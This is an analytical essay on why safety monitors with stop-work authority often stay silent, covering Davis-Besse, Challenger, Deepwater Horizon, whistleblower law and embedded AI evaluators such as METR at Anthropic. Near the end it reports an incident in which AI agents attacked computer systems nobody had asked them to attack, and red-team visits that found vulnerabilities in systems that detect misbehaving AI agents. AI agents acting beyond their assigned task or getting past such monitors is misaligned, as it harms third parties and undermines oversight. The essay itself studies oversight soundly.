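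According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), NRC staff argued in 2025 that other safeguards would reveal any loss of objectivity during a longer posting. The agency discourages resident inspectors from attending social events with plant employees and makes them disclose any earlier relationships. Each inspector must also spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, under a manual the NRC (2026) issued in June. In 2025 the agency missed its target for giving inspectors this wider experience, which it attributed to a government shutdown.

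Under the same manual, a new resident normally overlaps with his predecessor for about three months. The overlap helps preserve knowledge that rotation can lose, as it did at Upper Big Branch, where new officials never learned about the earlier burst of methane. But an outgoing inspector who has become too trusting may also pass on his view of which problems are not worth pursuing.

Gujarat's repeat readings suggest a way to catch bias without moving experienced people. The NRC could have a second inspector repeat a random sample of a resident's inspections without seeing his results, then compare the two sets of findings. This would work well for a valve or a logbook, which two people can examine separately, but less well for judging whether a plant's managers take safety seriously, because the second inspector would lack the years of observation behind the resident's opinion.

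## Why monitors with authority often do not use it

A monitor who sees a danger and has the authority to stop the work may still say nothing. He usually has to decide before he knows whether he is right, and he can face serious consequences for stopping the work even if he is.

### A model of the choice

Let *p* be the probability the monitor assigns to the danger being real. If he stops the work and is right, he gains *B*, perhaps in reputation. If he stops it and is wrong, he loses *C*. Either way, he may also lose *R* through retaliation. If he stays silent and the danger is real, a disaster follows and he loses *N* through blame or guilt. If he stays silent and the danger is not real, nothing happens to him.

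On average, stopping is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *R* to him, and silence is worth −*pN*. He does better by stopping if *p* is above the threshold

*p*\* = (*C* + *R*) / (*B* + *N* + *C*).

All the numbers here are illustrative. With *B* = 1, *N* = 4, *C* = 5 and *R* = 2, the threshold is 0.70, so he should stop the work only if he is at least 70% sure. Changing what he stands to gain or lose moves the threshold a long way:

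| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| No retaliation (*R* = 0) | 0.50 |
| Mistakes cost less (*C* = 1) | 0.50 |
| Silence before a disaster costs more (*N* = 20) | 0.27 |
| No retaliation, and mistakes cost less (*R* = 0, *C* = 1) | 0.17 |

Suppose a stop does society 10 units of harm and a disaster does 1,000. Society should then want a stop whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. A monitor whose threshold is 70% will stay silent about every danger between 1% and 70%, although everyone else would be better off if he spoke. Even the most favorable arrangement in the table leaves his threshold at 17%. If stopping did him no personal harm, his threshold would fall too far, to zero, and he would stop work on the slightest suspicion.

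If *R* is greater than *B* + *N*, the threshold is above 1, and a monitor who cares only about these consequences will stay silent even when he is certain.

A successful stop also prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed. Suppose that only half of all correct stops can later be shown to have been correct, and that colleagues treat the rest as mistakes. With the first set of numbers, the threshold rises from 0.70 to 1. With the lowest costs in the table, it rises only from 0.17 to 0.20, because a monitor whose employer forgives mistakes has much less need to prove that a stop was correct.

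### Davis-Besse

The water in the reactor at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction but corrodes ordinary steel. A six-inch-thick steel cap called the vessel head covers the reactor, and 69 tubes called nozzles pass through the cap. In early 2001, another plant found cracks running around some of its nozzles. If such a crack went all the way round, the nozzle could shoot out and the reactor could lose the water that cools its fuel.

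In August the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Inspecting the nozzles required shutting down the reactor. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until 30 March 2002, when it planned to refuel. By mid-November, inspections had found cracks in all six of the other reactors from the same manufacturer.

The agency's Inspector General reconstructed what happened next in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year. The director of the NRC's reactor office, who had the power to sign it, wrote that running any longer without an inspection was "unacceptable". The agency's lawyers raised no objection, and on 21 November the draft went to the commissioners.

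Six days later, a senior manager told FirstEnergy's nuclear president about the draft order and asked whether the company could do anything to avert it. The company offered to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then, and take some other precautions. A group of 12 to 16 NRC staff met to discuss the offer and voted twice. In the first vote, three still wanted the order. The manager running the meeting then asked whether they thought a nozzle failure or other serious event would happen before 16 February. Everyone agreed this was unlikely. The three dissenters later told the director they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and he never issued the order.

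The second question was much easier for the company to win. The NRC may act when it lacks "reasonable assurance" that a plant is safe. An engineer who thinks an accident is 5% likely can honestly say both that an accident is unlikely and that he has no reasonable assurance that the plant is safe.

After the plant shut down in February, workers repairing a nozzle found a cavity beside it, about five inches long and four to five inches wide. Leaking acid had eaten through all six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold in the coolant. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) adds that the lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

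The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had informally begun to demand absolute proof of a problem before shutting a plant, and that a wish to spare FirstEnergy expense had largely driven the delay. One official said lawsuits were so burdensome that the agency tried to prepare for a "guaranteed win" and hesitated in grey cases. Yet FirstEnergy's president said he had told the director that the plant would shut down before the end of the year if the NRC's experts remained unconvinced, and that a telephone call would be enough. The director confirmed that the company had offered to shut down without an order. The staff had apparently overestimated how much trouble a shutdown would cause them.

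The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), rejected nearly all of this in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He replied for a unanimous commission that the experts had found no significant safety concern in a short delay, and that the August request had always allowed plants to justify a later date. The cracks were within the range the staff had predicted. Nobody deciding on the delay had known about the corrosion, so he called the criticism "Monday-morning quarterbacking". He wrote that the order was a precaution and that the NRC would have issued it if the company had not justified the delay. He conceded only that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood the company's precautions.

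Meserve is right that the cavity does not prove the staff misjudged the cracks, but his reply does not settle whether they asked for the right kind of evidence. GAO found that the NRC had no written guidance on when to shut a plant, so the staff had used guidance for licence changes, which set out five safety principles. In September the staff had concluded that Davis-Besse failed four of them. GAO found no record of how the company's offer had changed this, and one NRC official called the offered measures "window dressing". The agency wanted proof of a leak but could get it only by shutting the plant down to look, which GAO called a "Catch-22". GAO could not judge whether the decision had been reasonable, and found nothing in the records to confirm or refute the charge about money.

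The NRC estimated that a cracked nozzle had about a 1 in 50 chance per year of causing an accident, or roughly 1 in 400 over the 47 extra days. Shutting down on time was therefore worthwhile if such an accident would cost more than about 400 times as much as the early shutdown. GAO's consultants found serious flaws in the NRC's calculations, and GAO concluded that the calculations understated the risk.

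An inspection can also find dangers that nobody was looking for, as this one did, so a monitor who considers only the danger they already suspect will stop work too rarely. GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for shutdown decisions, but the NRC refused.

### Challenger

The burden of proof shifted over several weeks at Davis-Besse, but in one evening before the Challenger launch, according to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

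Morton Thiokol made the space shuttle's booster rockets, whose joints were sealed with rubber O-rings. The forecast for the launch on 28 January 1986 was about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and soot had blown past some of them. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended not flying with O-rings colder than 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol could therefore stop the launch just by withholding its approval.

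Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that there was no launch rule about the temperature of the joints. Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and it might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. Thiokol's managers asked to talk privately and took about thirty minutes. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior executive then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to "take off his engineering hat". Lund and three other managers decided to recommend launching. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke. The next morning a joint failed, and all seven astronauts died.

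Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening, without his noticing, it had to show that they were not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work", he said. When someone on the call asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, he had none to give.

No such proof was possible. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that five of the joints did not fail, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. The engineers knew only that cold made the rubber stiffer and slower to seal, which raised the probability of a failure. A monitor who must prove that a disaster will happen has a threshold of 1, whatever his incentives.

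NASA's managers had some reason for doubt. Soot had also blown past the seals on a flight at 75°F, so cold was not the only cause. Hardy thought the discussion was like many others before a launch, and the executive who had spoken to Lund said NASA's remarks made little difference to him. But the 24 successful flights were weak evidence about this launch, because all of them had launched in much warmer weather.

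Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, was unusual in openly considering the model's *N*. He told NASA's managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the conditions the motor was qualified for. The managers in Utah may have thought more about an unhappy customer. Boisjoly believed they were under a lot of pressure, though he also accepted their right to overrule him.

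Mulloy did not tell NASA's most senior launch officials about the argument, partly because the launch broke no rule. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

### Deepwater Horizon

Any worker on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, could stop a job without a manager's permission if it seemed unsafe. BP, which was drilling the well, and Transocean, which owned the rig, both had policies that allowed this.

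On 20 April 2010, the crew had nearly finished the well and had to check that the cement at the bottom would keep oil and gas out. In a negative pressure test, a crew lowers the pressure in the well, and it stays low if the seal is good. But the pressure in the drill pipe kept climbing back, eventually to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. Some of the men thought the reading was harmless and came from heavy fluid higher in the well pressing on the pipe. They repeated the test on a second pipe, which showed no flow, although the first still showed high pressure.

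They accepted the second result. BP's lawyers told a House committee that company officials decided at 8 p.m. to end the test and carry on, according to a committee memo quoted in emptywheel's *BP Fixed a Negative Pressure Test Before the Well Blew* (2010). The well blew out less than two hours later. The explosion killed 11 workers and sent 17 others straight to hospital, according to the Chemical Safety Board (2016).

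A BP engineer with the relevant knowledge was visiting the rig, but nobody asked him about the test. The White House commission on the spill said that if anyone had consulted him or an engineer on shore, the blowout "might never have happened" (Claims Journal, 2011).

The men seem to have believed that the well had passed the test, which means their *p* was low, so fear of stopping may not be the main explanation. But what people expect to happen if they stop also affects what they believe. Someone who expects trouble for halting a late and expensive well has a reason to welcome a harmless explanation. Neither federal rules nor industry standards specified how to interpret the test, so no written guidance contradicted the explanation they preferred. They could also ask the engineer, which was much easier than stopping. Following a rule that someone outside the crew must review any unexplained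 reading would have taken very little courage.

### Stopping work in ordinary jobs

Researchers have also studied how workers decide whether to stop on ordinary days.

Weber, MacGregor and colleagues held focus groups with workers for *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (2018) and found that stopping work depends on more than a person's willingness. Workers worried about how others would react, whether they would seem credible, and whether their jobs were secure. A formal stop-work policy helped because they could point to it as their reason. A safety practitioner quoted by SHRM, an association of personnel managers, gave similar reasons for not using such a policy, including being new to a crew and hearing colleagues say that they had always done the job this way.

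Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, watched people at work instead of asking them to recall it. One of the researchers went out with six repair crews at a water company over three months. The crews often stopped work. More than half of the days observed included at least one stopped job, and workers who drove out alone handed all or part of almost half their jobs to another crew.

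These workers stopped because a job needed a bigger crew or different tools, or would outlast their shift. They did not think of this as a brave safety decision. They called the dispatchers, said what the job needed and drove on, and nobody asked them to justify the decision. In the model's terms, *C* and *R* were close to zero.

Formal procedures did much less. Crews filled in safety checklists before hazardous work, and under the rules they should normally cancel a job if they could not meet an item. All but one of the crews said some items were impossible. They ticked these, crossed them out or left them blank, and carried on. They reasoned that the next crew would face the same problem, so stopping would make nobody safer. The researcher saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement, when a worker found that a leak was beside a railway and asked for someone to watch for trains.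 The worker had not opened the checklist, but he evidently knew the rule, and stopping got him something he needed.

Havinga and colleagues concluded that companies should give workers other ways to complete a job and rely less on policies and assertiveness training. They note that one common kind of training, which airlines pioneered, has made people more willing to challenge superiors during training exercises, but that researchers have not found that the wider training programmes reduce accidents.

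The study covered one company, and most of the stops were over practical matters rather than threats to life. Crews kept going when a job was urgent and no other crew was free, and they disliked leaving a hole half dug or customers without water. The study is good evidence that people stop readily when stopping causes little disruption, but it does not show that the same people would have stopped the Challenger launch.

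### Lowering the threshold

Laws against retaliation can reduce *R*. An organisation can also change the other terms, or change the decision so that it depends less on one person's courage.

A written trigger reduces *C* because a monitor who follows an agreed rule is less to blame for a false alarm. If NASA had set a minimum temperature for the joints, launching below it would have required a waiver, and Thiokol's engineers would not have had to defend a number they had produced that afternoon. NASA did place a formal constraint on launches in 1985 because of O-ring damage, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last flight.

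Operators can also attack a trigger for being arbitrary. The NRC's staff had chosen 31 December because it gave plants time to find scarce inspectors and equipment. When the commissioners' assistants asked why the plant would be less safe on 5 January, the staff had no good answer and began to doubt their own order. Nearly every deadline or limit is arbitrary in this way, because a case just past it looks much like a case just before it. Whoever writes the rule should acknowledge this at the time and state what the operator must show to get an extension.

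Adding a second monitor can make a stop more or less likely, depending on the decision rule. Suppose each of two monitors would independently stop a dangerous operation 30% of the time. The chance of a stop is 51% if either can stop it alone, but only 9% if both must agree to stop it. It is therefore safer to require both monitors to approve continuing, so that either one can stop the operation.

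People who share a decision also share the blame for it. If a colleague takes half the blame for a mistaken stop, *C* in the first example falls from 5 to 2.5 and the threshold falls from 0.70 to 0.60. But if the colleague also takes half the blame for staying silent, *N* falls from 4 to 2 and the threshold rises to 0.82. In a large meeting like the one on Davis-Besse, each person bears very little of the blame for silence, especially when nobody records who voted for what. Each person should write down their view before the discussion starts.

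Small stops are easier to make if they happen often. The water crews learned when to hand over a job as part of learning the trade, so a stop did not mark anyone out as difficult. Quick review also makes Sweden's provisional stops easier to make. An AI deployment could copy the water company by letting a monitor send one task back to human staff, or to an older version of the model, while someone checked the new one. The work would still get done, and the monitor would have some practice before facing a decision to halt everything.

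The most direct remedy is to put the burden of proof on the operator, because this replaces the monitor's threshold with one closer to society's. The operator has to show that a danger is, say, less than 1% likely, whereas before the monitor had to be 70% sure of it. The operator can't proceed until it has relevant data. Thiokol had no flight data below 53°F, so under that rule nobody could have shown that a launch at 26°F was safe.

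NASA already required contractors to certify that their parts were ready to fly, and the NRC could already act whenever it lacked reasonable assurance of safety. Under pressure, people in both organisations started asking for proof of danger instead, and the man at Thiokol who had to answer did not notice the change until days later. One safeguard is to fix the wording of the question in advance and require the operator to answer it in writing. A monitor who is asked to prove that the system will fail can then point to the agreed question.

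## Legal protection for a monitor who says stop

Retaliation was one of the harms the monitor weighed, and removing it lowered his threshold for stopping work from 70% to 50%. Laws can protect him from some retaliation, but an operator can retaliate in several ways, and a law against one often doesn't prevent the others. The operator can dismiss him or sue him. It can abolish his office or replace its head. The US detention ombudsman lost nearly all its staff before it closed. The operator can also leave him in his job but cancel his badge or security clearance, so he no longer sees anything worth reporting.

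### Inspectors general

American inspectors general have strong protection on paper, considering that they can only make recommendations. They audit and investigate federal agencies from inside, and report to the agency's head and to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 of them. Inspectors general hire their own staff, can subpoena documents and have direct access to the agency's records. The agency's head cannot block an investigation, except in some national security cases. An amendment that CustomsMobile reproduces requires inspectors general to notify Congress if they report that the agency is withholding information and still do not have it 30 days later.

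An inspector general who finds a grave danger cannot halt the programme, even with the quickest tool available, the "seven-day letter". The inspector general immediately reports a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem to the agency's head, who must send the report to Congress unaltered within seven days, even if the head disagrees with it.

The president can dismiss most of the leading inspectors general without showing wrongdoing, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and substantive reasons. The Congressional Research Service (2025) places these rules between removal without limits and removal only for cause. Congress also restricted the president's power to put an inspector general on leave, which could sideline him without removing him. The president must usually give 15 days' notice first, and cannot put an inspector general on leave during the 30 days before a removal unless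 he specifically finds that the inspector general may pose a threat (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

President Trump dismissed 18 inspectors general without telling Congress first. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* describes the two-sentence email of 24 January 2025 that informed them and gave "changing priorities" as the reason. Agency heads then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. They lost that access at once, while the courts took eight months to rule on the dismissals.

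Eight of the inspectors general sued, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes concluded that Trump had almost undoubtedly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. If reinstated, they could have been dismissed again after 30 days' notice, so she did not think losing those 30 days was irreparable harm that justified an injunction. Government Executive (2025) reported that she called the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach".

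Her reasoning is sensible for the inspectors general themselves, since each had lost about a month in office. But the notice was also meant to benefit Congress. It gives legislators a month to ask why an inspector general is being removed, and nobody could give them that month afterwards. The top Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee had asked Trump for the notice and his reasons, and CBS News reported that he had not answered by the time of the ruling. He had already nominated replacements at five of the agencies. Reyes postponed the question of back pay, and in July 2026 the two sides were still preparing to ask for summary judgment.

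The inspector general offices survived, but in September 2025 White House budget officials withheld funding from the council they share. This took the council's public library of reports offline until November, along with several websites where people could report wrongdoing. The Congressional Research Service adds that some of the offices now have political appointees in management, and cites an early analysis that found some were issuing dramatically fewer reports.

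Broadwater (2026), in *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission*, reported that some of the new inspectors general have overtly political backgrounds. They have focused on alleged fraud in the states instead of scrutinising their own agencies. Rules about dismissal can do little about this, because an ally who takes over the office also gains its powers and independence.

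### Regulators after Trump v. Slaughter

The leaders of many regulators used to have more protection than inspectors general, because the president could dismiss them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court removed most of this protection on 29 June 2026, when it ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot stop a president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Court also overruled a 1935 decision that had allowed such limits. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove anyone who exercises it for him. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the ruling will probably affect dozens of commissions that make binding rules, judge cases or take private parties to court.

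The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a body of this kind. Trump had already dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. The resident inspectors keep their jobs and their access, but the president can probably now fire at will the commissioners who would have to back an expensive shutdown. The same is probably true of the commission that hears mine operators' appeals against stop orders. An inspector can still order miners out of a mine, but a president who dislikes such orders can more easily change who reviews them.

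A democratic argument for the majority's view is that voters cannot remove a commissioner who is wrong, but under this ruling they can at least remove the president who keeps him. The three dissenting justices replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the decision unsettles more than a century of practice. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies so much power if it had known the president would control them. Congress could now take back some of that power, but it would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

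In Trump v. Cook, decided the same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". A bank examiner there therefore has better-protected superiors than one at the OCC, whose head the president could already remove.

Most monitors who work for the American government are ordinary employees, and the Court did not decide what happens to them. By law, an agency can dismiss them only "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", after giving notice and a chance to reply. The Trump administration has argued that the Constitution lets it ignore such limits.

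So far, district judges have mostly been unconvinced that Article II overrides job protections for officials who work under an agency's leaders. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes how the first ruling on the question after *Slaughter* upheld those protections. In October, Judge Furman ruled in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (2026) that the department had unlawfully fired a prosecutor, whom it dismissed by email without notice (CBS News, *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*). In December, another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's case go ahead (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*). Higher courts could still disagree.

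### Data protection officers

European law protects one kind of embedded monitor, the data protection officer, more directly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations that handle personal data to appoint one, who may be an employee. Under Article 38(3), the organisation may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise him "for performing his tasks". He reports directly to its highest level of management.

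Article 38(3) bans dismissing a data protection officer "for performing his tasks", so an employer could give some other reason as a pretext. In *Leistritz* (2022), a German company had dismissed its officer, saying that it was reorganising and would give the work to an outside provider. The Court of Justice of the European Union read the article as a ban on dismissals connected with the officer's tasks, so an employer with an unrelated reason can still dismiss the officer. But the Court also allowed member states to be stricter. German law requires a serious cause even when the dismissal is unrelated to the officer's tasks, and that rule can stand as long as it does not keep an unqualified or negligent officer in the post.

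In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the Court added that the officer may not hold a second role that involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. Applied to AI, the same principle would bar one person from being responsible both for making a deployment succeed and for judging whether it is safe.

The officer has no power to stop the processing. His tasks are to advise, to check compliance and to deal with the national data protection authority, which can ban it. Article 38(3) should therefore protect an officer who advises a halt or takes the matter to the authority, but it would not obviously protect one who switched off the database himself.

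### Reports, refusals and stops

In the United States, two similar statutes protect contractors' employees. 10 U.S.C. 4701 covers contractors for the Defense Department and NASA, and 41 U.S.C. 4712 covers those for most other agencies. A contractor may not punish an employee for disclosing what he reasonably believes is gross mismanagement of the contract, a violation of law related to the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. He can make the disclosure to Congress, an inspector general, the official who oversees the contract, or a manager at his own company who handles misconduct. It helps that the statutes include the last two, since an embedded monitor would naturally go to his own manager or the contract official first.

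Neither statute applies to intelligence agencies, or to disclosures about their activities by their contractors' employees. Another law, 50 U.S.C. 3234, protects those employees if they use approved channels, but they have to rely on executive branch officials to enforce it. OpenAI's cleared researchers would therefore probably have weaker protection if the company lifted its ban on work for intelligence agencies.

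California's SB 53, a law written for AI developers, has since January 2026 protected employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or someone at the company who can investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", roughly an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway.

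However, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the law may give little help to a researcher who thinks a lawful military use of a model is dangerous.

From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Under the directive, an employer who punishes a whistleblower has to prove that it had other grounds. The directive also protects whistleblowers from most lawsuits over what they revealed, if they reasonably thought it necessary to reveal it. But it does not change the rules on classified information, and the AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

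Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which went to committee in May 2025 and was still there in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The bill's stated purpose is to protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations.

These whistleblower laws protect people who report a danger. If a monitor halts the work himself, his employer could discipline him for exceeding his authority rather than for making a report.

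Some laws protect workers who refuse to take part in illegal acts. American nuclear workers may refuse to take part in a practice that breaks nuclear safety law, if they have told their employer why it is illegal. California's Labor Code protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking any law or regulation, and federal civil servants have a similar right to refuse unlawful orders. These protections don't cover refusals to do lawful but dangerous work. Launching Challenger in the cold broke no rule, and running an AI model that has begun to behave oddly may not break one either. Sweden's safety representatives are better protected, because they may halt lawful work if it is dangerous enough and do not have to pay for damage the stop causes.

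| Law | Who it protects | Reporting a danger | Refusing or stopping work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 38(3) | Data protection officers | Yes, as part of their tasks | Advice to stop, but not a stop |
| 10 U.S.C. 4701 and 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Federal contractors' employees | Yes, outside intelligence work | No |
| SB 53 | AI developers' safety staff in California | Yes, for catastrophic risks and breaches of the law | No |
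| California Labor Code | Employees in California | Yes, for violations of law | Refusal to break the law |
| EU whistleblower directive | People who report breaches of the AI Act | Yes | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Nobody yet, as it is only a bill | Its stated purpose | Not in its stated purpose |
| Swedish Work Environment Act | Safety representatives | Yes | Yes, for immediate and serious danger |

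### How often complaints succeed

Employees who complain of retaliation seldom win. The best-known figures come from *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), Richard Moberly's study of the first three years of decisions under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects people who report fraud at listed companies. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the first stage and 6.5% of appeals.

If everyone who lost had appealed, and had won at that rate, about 10% would have succeeded in the end. If a win fully compensated the employee, the monitor's expected loss from retaliation in the earlier model would fall from 2 to 1.8, and his threshold for stopping work would fall only from 70% to 68%.

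This calculation probably understates what such laws achieve. Some employees settle, which does not count as a win, and some complaints lack merit. The fear of a lawsuit may also keep an employer from retaliating, which a count of complaints cannot show. But a monitor deciding whether to speak up has probably heard of colleagues who lost.

Even an employee who wins his case may wait a long time. A defence contractor's employee must first complain to the Defense Department's inspector general, who has 180 days to investigate and can take up to 180 more if the employee agrees. The employee must wait at least 210 days before he can sue, unless the department denies his complaint sooner. In 2015, GAO reported that the same office's investigations of retaliation against members of the armed forces took 526 days on average, almost three times as long as the department's rules allowed. Storch ran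 that office until January 2025, and a contractor employee's protection against dismissal depends partly on whether the inspector general is also protected from dismissal.

Civil servants can wait even longer. They appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022 and ended that period with a backlog of about 3,800 cases.

### Losing a clearance

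Courts will review a dismissal but rarely the loss of a security clearance. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base in Washington state, lost his job when the Navy denied him a clearance, partly because of old criminal convictions. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board could review whether the Navy had followed proper procedures, but not whether it was right to deny the clearance.

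The Court reasoned mainly that the president controls access to national security information as commander in chief, and that a clearance decision is a prediction about what someone might do, which outsiders are badly placed to second-guess. Nobody has a right to a clearance, and the Court wrote that officials should "err, if they must, on the side of denials". Courts will still hear some constitutional claims, and the Court left Congress free to provide for more review.

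For most jobs this caution is reasonable, because wrongly clearing a spy can do far more damage than wrongly excluding a labourer. It works badly for a safety monitor, because excluding him may leave a danger undetected. It also puts the burden of proof on him, since any doubt about him counts against his clearance, while the operator can keep running a system whose safety is in doubt.

Contractors' employees who hold security clearances do have some protection. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for an engineer who had lost his clearance, and then his career, on the word of informants he could not question. It held that neither Congress nor the president had authorised such a procedure. President Eisenhower introduced a better procedure the next year. An employee now normally gets a written statement of reasons, can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and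 can appeal the decision within the Defense Department.

Congress has also banned officials from revoking a security clearance to punish a protected disclosure, and the ban covers contractors' employees. People who think this has happened to them can appeal within the agency and then ask a panel of inspectors general for a review. The law gives them no right to sue over the merits of the decision.

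The Atomic Energy Commission revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, a day before his contract as a consultant to the commission was due to expire. The charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, which it had been his job to advise on, but the commission based its decision on his character and associations. In 2022, 55 years after his death, the Department of Energy cancelled the decision because the process had been flawed.

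An officer who is tired of a researcher's objections may be able to cut off his access to the system's logs without revoking his clearance, by deciding that the researcher no longer has a need to know what is in them. The researcher would still have his job, and would not be entitled to a hearing.

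## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An AI company cannot fire outside evaluators or block their promotion, but it can end their access. In autumn 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access close to an employee's. The team can see a great deal and publish its conclusions, but Anthropic has not announced that the team can stop the training or release of a model.

### Amodei's commitment

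In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should improve their AI models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

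Amodei proposed that every leading developer admit embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trained them. He considered this the key to verifying any promise to slow down. His list of the evaluators' tasks does not include halting work, and he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

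His comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks describes the evaluators' access better than their authority. Anthropic chose METR and set the terms, whereas a bank can't choose its examiner or set the examiner's terms. Some bank examiners, despite their legal powers, still came to defer to the banks they examined.

On 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence extended part of the idea to other companies. Anthropic, which signed it, says the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge does not settle what an evaluator may see or what a company must do if the evaluator finds a danger.

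### The terms for METR

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance. But Anthropic decides what falls within those categories, so they limit what it can have removed only to the extent that it reads them narrowly.

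Anthropic's criteria for an independent evaluator include holding no equity in the company. METR is funded mainly by donations and does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use a significant number of free tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need Anthropic's money to survive. Anthropic pays METR no fee, unlike the plants under Gujarat's old rules, but it still chooses its evaluator.

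Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, warned that evaluators need the right expertise as well as access. Evaluators may also need to test the harness, the software around the model in an AI agent, because a good harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who tests only the model could underestimate what the company's own staff can do with it.

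OpenAI's nearest equivalent was much shorter. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, also for three weeks, with similar results. Short visits can evidently find serious flaws, but evaluators who have left cannot easily check whether the company fixed them.

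### What METR found in November

In its first big assessment under high access, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work began before the October announcement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR received between 12 August and 29 October, including test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

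Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. METR's main analysis of test scores gave 1.9 times the old rate, but other assumptions about how hard the tests were gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR also judged that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. Taken literally, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI.

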